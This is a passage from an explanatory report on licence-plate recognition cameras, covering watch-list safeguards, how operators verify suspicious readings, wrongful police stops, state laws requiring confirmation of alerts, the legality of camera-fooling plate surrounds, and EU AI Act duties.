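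Requiring officers to type a reason is a weak safeguard because some, according to TechSpot, have entered nonsense. A case number that the system checks against police records is harder to invent. The log should also cover the supplier's staff and contractors, so that the police force can see who opened a picture. *Has Flock Been Hacked?* (2026), from Have I Been Flocked, a site critical of the company, says that foreign contractors review Flock's images and audio. Nothing suggests that they have tampered with any. The force should keep a copy of the log where neither its own administrators nor the supplier's can edit it.

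A false watch-list entry can do more direct harm than most attacks on the camera. If an employee adds an innocent person's plate, the camera reads it correctly and the alert matches the list, so the usual advice to compare the picture with the plate doesn't reveal the error. Under dual approval, one person proposes an entry and a second checks it against the case record before it takes effect. An urgent search for a kidnapped child can't wait for a second check, so a single officer could make an entry that lapses after, say, four hours unless a colleague confirms it.

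Deletions need the same approval, although they are easy to forget because they cause no visible trouble. When an entry is deleted, the system can notify the officer who made it, since that officer is the person most likely to object to a false deletion.

Expiry dates deal with entries that nobody remembers to remove, like those behind the false alerts in Los Angeles. Suppose agencies add 10,000 plates a month and forget to remove 2% of them. Without expiry dates, 2,400 outdated entries build up in a year. If every entry lapses after three months unless someone renews it, the number levels off at about 600. An entry that is still valid could also lapse, so the system should warn the responsible officer a week beforehand and record who let it lapse. Each entry should carry its own expiry date, so that a patrol car can delete it on time even when offline.

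Operators also need to check that every copy of the list is the same. The server can compute a hash of the full list, sorted in a fixed order, and compare it with the hash of the copy in each patrol car and camera system. This detects the replacement of one plate with another, which a count of entries would miss. If the hashes differ after an update, a line-by-line comparison will find the entries that differ, and the approval records should show who changed them. A plate with no approval record may result from a failed update, but someone should investigate it before officers act on another alert for that car.

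## Handling a suspected case: verification, evidence and law

When a reading looks wrong, the operator has to keep officers from acting on it and save the evidence before the system deletes it. Most suspicious readings will turn out to be ordinary errors, so the same procedure has to work for both a muddy plate and an attack.

### The order of work

1. Save the original picture, the reading, its confidence score, the camera's settings and the software version. Put a copy where automatic deletion cannot reach it.
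2. Ask a person to read the plate from the picture before seeing the software's answer. Someone who already knows that the software read an 8 is more likely to see an 8.
3. Compare the other pictures from the same pass, then the readings from neighbouring cameras.
4. Inspect the vehicle, with an infrared viewer if possible. If many vehicles are affected, inspect the camera instead.
5. Classify the cause as a misread, a bad watch-list entry, a copied plate, a deliberate alteration, tampering with the system, or unknown.
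6. Correct the record without erasing the original entry, and tell everyone who received the alert.
7. Add the pictures, labelled with the true plate, to the set used to test each software update.

Saving the images is urgent because state laws limit how long plate data can be kept. *Automatic License Plate Recognition Systems* (2025), a summary of American state laws by the Legislative Analysis and Public Policy Association, lists limits ranging from three minutes in New Hampshire to five years in Alabama. Drivers may need the same images to defend themselves. Minnesota lets some people who face a criminal charge or complaint ask police to preserve the data, and Nebraska and Utah give defendants a similar right. These rules may not help a driver whom police stop and then release without charge.

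Knowing the software version lets an investigator repeat the reading. Suppose a car with a printed surround passed several cameras, and the software misread 14 of the 20 saved pictures. The investigator can digitally replace the surround with a plain border and run the same version again. If the software now misreads only one picture, the surround almost certainly caused the errors. That doesn't prove intent, since the driver may have bought the surround for its looks.

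The operator should hold back some confirmed cases for testing when it sends the others to the manufacturer for training, because a model will probably read correctly any picture it has trained on, even if it still fails on similar ones.

### How innocent drivers get stopped

On 28 June 2026, four police cars boxed in the journalist Joel Feder and his wife in a shopping centre car park in Plymouth, Minnesota. Feder (2026) writes in *How Flock Cameras Wrongly Tracked Me for Days Over ‘Stolen’ Plates* that officers had their hands on their guns. He was testing a Range Rover with the New Jersey manufacturer's plate 34 10 DTM, whose middle two digits are much smaller than the rest.

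The alert was for 34 DTM. Plymouth Police Department's *Incident Report* (2026) traces it to a different plate, 34 03 DTM, which was lost, not stolen, at a photo shoot in Los Angeles. The report of its loss left out the small digits. Feder says the camera also failed to register the small digits on his own plate, whereas Schneier reproduced an explanation that a setting for partial matches was at fault. Under both explanations, the problem began with the incomplete entry.

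The officer did check the alert by looking up 34DTM in the FBI's national crime database, and he found the record of the lost plate. But 34DTM was the number in the alert, so his search only repeated the mistake. A search for 3410DTM, the number on the car, would have tested the alert. Feder writes that the picture in the officer's Flock app showed all seven characters clearly.

Police told Feder that cameras were tracking four other cars with similar plates in Minnesota that week. Pickup Truck Talk's *Flock Camera AI Screw-Up Led to My 90-Minute Police Traffic Stop* (2026) describes a second motoring journalist's stop over the same missing plate. The Plymouth officer advised the manufacturer to ask Los Angeles police to correct the entry. It would have been safer for the officer to contact them himself as well, because every other car with a similar plate remained at risk of being stopped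 until they corrected it.

The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026) collects such cases from news reports and court records. The institute is suing two cities over their plate readers, so it has an interest in the subject. It counted at least 27 cases since 2018, and its list has since grown to 37 entries. It attributes about a third of the errors to machines and the rest to people.

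The split is approximate, because the institute lists Feder's stop as a misread. It also lists as a misread a 2020 stop in Aurora, Colorado, in which police forced a mother and her family, including a six-year-old, to lie face down on hot pavement. CBS News reports that police had wrongly matched the family's Colorado plate to a Montana motorcycle with the same number.

| Cause | Example | Check that could have caught it |
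|---|---|---|
| Misread character | Española, New Mexico, 2023: a 2 read as a 7 | Read the plate by eye |
| Same number, different state | Aurora, 2020 | Compare the state and type of vehicle |
| Incomplete entry | Plymouth, 2026 | Look up the number on the car |
| Outdated entry | Hercules, California, 2018: a recovered rental car | Call the agency that made the entry |
| Wrong plate entered | Three Colorado drivers, 2025 and 2026 | Compare the entry with the case file |

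The misread in Española ended with a 12-year-old in handcuffs, CBS News reports. In Toledo, Ohio, officers held a driver at gunpoint, set a dog on him and jailed him for several hours after a plate reader misread a 7 as a 2. In both cases, officers could have read the plate themselves in seconds. That check would not have helped the drivers in the last two rows, whose plates really were on the list.

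### Which states require a check before a stop

An alert alone is poor grounds for a stop, because the camera may have misread the plate, as often happened in Roseville, or the watch list may be out of date, as in Los Angeles. Laws in at least three states require an officer to have either an independent reason for the stop or a confirmed match, but each state defines a confirmed match differently.

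| State | What the officer must confirm | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Montana | The plate on the car matches the image on the reader | Misreads, if the officer compares only the picture |
| Virginia | The plate or the vehicle's features match the database entry | Outdated or incorrect entries |
| Washington | The plate matches the image, and the vehicle really is on a list | Incorrect entries on the original list |

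Montana's wording is the weakest. A photograph of a plate will match that plate even when the software has misread it, so to catch the error the officer also has to compare the plate with the text of the alert. The Code of Virginia's *Use of automatic license plate recognition systems by law-enforcement agencies* avoids that problem but lets officers confirm "identifying characteristics" instead of the plate, so the wrong car could pass if it is a common model in a common colour.

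Washington's law took effect on 30 March 2026. It requires confirmation "by other means" that the vehicle is listed, according to MRSC's *What to Know About the New Restrictions on Flock*, a guide from a non-profit that advises the state's local governments. This check should catch an entry that the original agency has deleted but a patrol car still holds. Feder could still have been stopped under this rule if the officer had again searched for the alert's text.

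Virginia and Washington also give officers a reason to comply. Virginia bars prosecutors from using evidence from a stop that broke the rule, and Washington generally excludes information that police obtained by knowingly breaking its law.

Other states may follow. A 2026 bill in the Arizona Legislature would require officers to verify an alert through a central database before acting on it alone, but only "if practicable", which leaves the decision largely to the officer. A California bill to regulate the cameras died, the fifth such failure, according to CalMatters' *California kills bill regulating Flock cameras even as public rage grows* (2026). At least 28 states have some law on plate readers, according to State of Surveillance's *License Plate Reader Laws by State (2026)* (2026), though many of these laws deal mainly with privacy and data sharing.

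The Major Cities Chiefs Association's *Automated License Plate Reader Technology in Law Enforcement* (2023) recommends confirming an alert's accuracy before any enforcement action. The Policing Project's *Model ALPR Statute* would make confirming the plate a legal duty.

Where no such law applies, American courts have differed on whether an alert justifies a stop. Police normally need "reasonable suspicion", meaning specific facts that point to an offence, to stop a car. In *Hernandez-Lopez v. State*, a Georgia appeals court found that an alert met this standard because it named a wanted person and the alleged offence and included a photograph of the plate and vehicle. The court also rejected the argument that a plate reader must meet the same requirements as a radar gun before its results can be used. New York's highest court, by contrast, rejected a stop based on a false "impounded vehicle"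 alert, according to TheNewspaper.com's *New York High Court Rejects License Plate Reader Stop*.

In *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), officers held a woman at gunpoint after a plate reader misread her plate. They had not first checked the plate against the alert, and a federal appeals court allowed her claim to go to a jury. A fact sheet by the Legislative Analysis and Public Policy Association includes this case and two other federal appeals cases on plate readers.

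### Whether officers make the check

Nobody has good figures on how often officers skip the check. In nearly two-thirds of the cases that the Institute for Justice analysed, officers realised the mistake only after pointing guns at innocent people. Stops at gunpoint are the most likely to reach the news, so the share among all mistaken stops is probably lower.

Oak Park, Illinois, was the only place the institute found that regularly published its errors. In a typical reporting period, at least a third of the stops there that followed a Flock alert ended with police releasing the driver because of problems with the data. Some of those officers may have checked the plate properly but relied on an outdated entry.

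The Roseville Police Department describes a stricter routine. A dispatcher compares the picture with the listed plate and calls the agency that listed it. An officer then finds the car and reads the number on its physical plate to the dispatcher. The department says none of its misreads led to a stop. If so, careful checking can prevent mistaken stops even when alerts are very unreliable.

Virginia requires every agency to report how many vehicles it stopped because of alerts, but not how many of those stops were mistaken. Adding that number would take little effort and would show whether the state's verification rule works.

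### When the check comes too late

An impersonation attack could put an uninvolved driver through the same ordeal, and a roadside check might not prevent it. Suppose a robber's car carries a pattern that makes cameras record a neighbour's plate. Police find that number in the log near the robbery and add it to the watch list. When a camera later reads the neighbour's genuine plate correctly, the officer compares the plate with the list and finds that they match.

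The only evidence of the mistake is the picture taken near the robbery, so a person has to read the plate in it before the number goes on the list. No such attack on police is documented, but the printed surround in the Texas study sometimes made an open-source reader return a false plate number chosen in advance.

Mistakes in searches of camera records have put people in jail. In 2025, San Diego police were looking for a red Alfa Romeo after an attempted carjacking but had no plate number. Flock's search returned a different red Alfa Romeo, which had been five miles away at the time. One passenger spent nearly a month in jail, according to the Institute for Justice. Roseville's six steps apply to alerts, so search results need a similar check.

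### What the law says about altered plates

Laws on altered plates were mostly written to deal with dirt, covers and false numbers. How they apply to a pattern computed to mislead a camera depends on whether they protect a plate's readability by people, by cameras, or by both.

| Rule | What it turns on | A computed surround outside the plate |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, 2025 | Legibility, detectability or the ability to record the plate | Probably covered if it disrupts cameras |
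| Texas, § 504.945 | Readability and detectability of the plate | Disputed |
| UK display regulations | Legibility to the eye, or a true photograph | Probably not covered |
| UK fraud offence | Fraudulent use or alteration | Depends on intent and use |

Florida's law is the broadest. According to Carscoops' *A Legal Plate Sticker That Fools Police AI Cameras*, it covers devices that interfere with a plate's "detectability" or the ability to record it, even if people can read every character. Carscoops concludes that a driver could go to jail there for using Benn Jordan's clear sticker, although it is unclear whether legislators had such patterns in mind.

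Kalidasu and Ganapathy argue that their surround is lawful in Texas because it sits behind the plate and covers none of it. The state's code prohibits certain coatings and coverings, as well as stickers or "other insignia" attached to the plate. The researchers cite *United States v. Granado*, which held that a plate frame is not an insignia. Courts in *State of Texas v. Johnson* and *United States v. Trevino* found that frames can break the law if they hide some of the plate's text, but the researchers' surround hides none.

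The argument is plausible, but no court has ruled on a surround designed to defeat software. The paragraph on coatings also mentions "other material" that distorts a plate's "detectability". A prosecutor could argue that this describes the surround, and the defence would reply that the plate itself has nothing on it. A driver who relied on the researchers' reading would be taking a real risk.

British regulations prohibit treating a plate so that it is harder to read by eye or so that the treatment impairs "a true photographic image" of it. A ghost plate clearly breaks the second rule, whatever the driver intended. A computed surround may not, because the photograph is accurate and only the software misreads the plate. The usual penalty for an illegal plate is £100, but a court can impose up to £1,000. Fraudulently using a registration, as the driver of a cloned car does, can lead to up to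 two years in prison.

Those fines are small for someone avoiding daily road charges. In January 2026 the British government consulted on tougher penalties for illegal plates, including penalty points. The policing team the Department for Transport announced in September should make detection more likely, which may deter drivers more than a higher fine that few expect to pay.

### Should it be illegal to confuse only the camera?

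Supporters of a ban can point out that cameras now read far more plates than officers do, so a plate that only people can read no longer serves much of its purpose. Impersonating another car's plate also harms that car's owner. Kalidasu and Ganapathy write that if a pattern breaks no clear law, police may struggle to stop its use, and operators would have to rely on better software, which they call an imperfect solution.

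The repair-rights campaigner Louis Rossmann objects that Florida has in effect criminalised tools that challenge surveillance, even when a person can still identify the car and nobody has used it in a crime. A broad ban could also deter independent researchers from testing the cameras.

A law that looked only at the effect on cameras could also make offenders of people who had simply fitted a plate badly, because drivers cannot know how a police camera's secret software will respond to an ordinary plate frame or a badly placed screw. Requiring proof that the driver meant to defeat the camera would protect these people and most researchers. It would make prosecutions harder, but a pattern computed for one car's plate is fairly strong evidence of intent. Making a camera record somebody else's number deserves the heavier penalty.

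### What European law requires of the systems

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires makers of "high-risk" AI systems to ensure an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, and to state the accuracy in the instructions. Where appropriate, they must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks. The article lists poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err, which would include adversarial patterns. It sets no minimum score, so a buyer still has to decide how many failures to accept.

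The Act classifies cameras that compare passers-by with a watch list of faces as high-risk, and police may use them live in public only in narrow circumstances. Software that only confirms that a traveller matches a passport is not classified as high-risk biometric identification. An ordinary plate reader is probably not high-risk either, because a registration number is not biometric data, but a system that used plate records to profile suspects could be.

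Police forces that use high-risk systems have duties of their own, including ensuring human oversight and keeping logs for at least six months. For face identification, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though national law can exempt police from this requirement on the grounds that it is disproportionate.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the systems on this list. The Act may never cover plate readers, but police forces buying them can already write the same requirements into the contract and add a pass mark, which the Act does not set.
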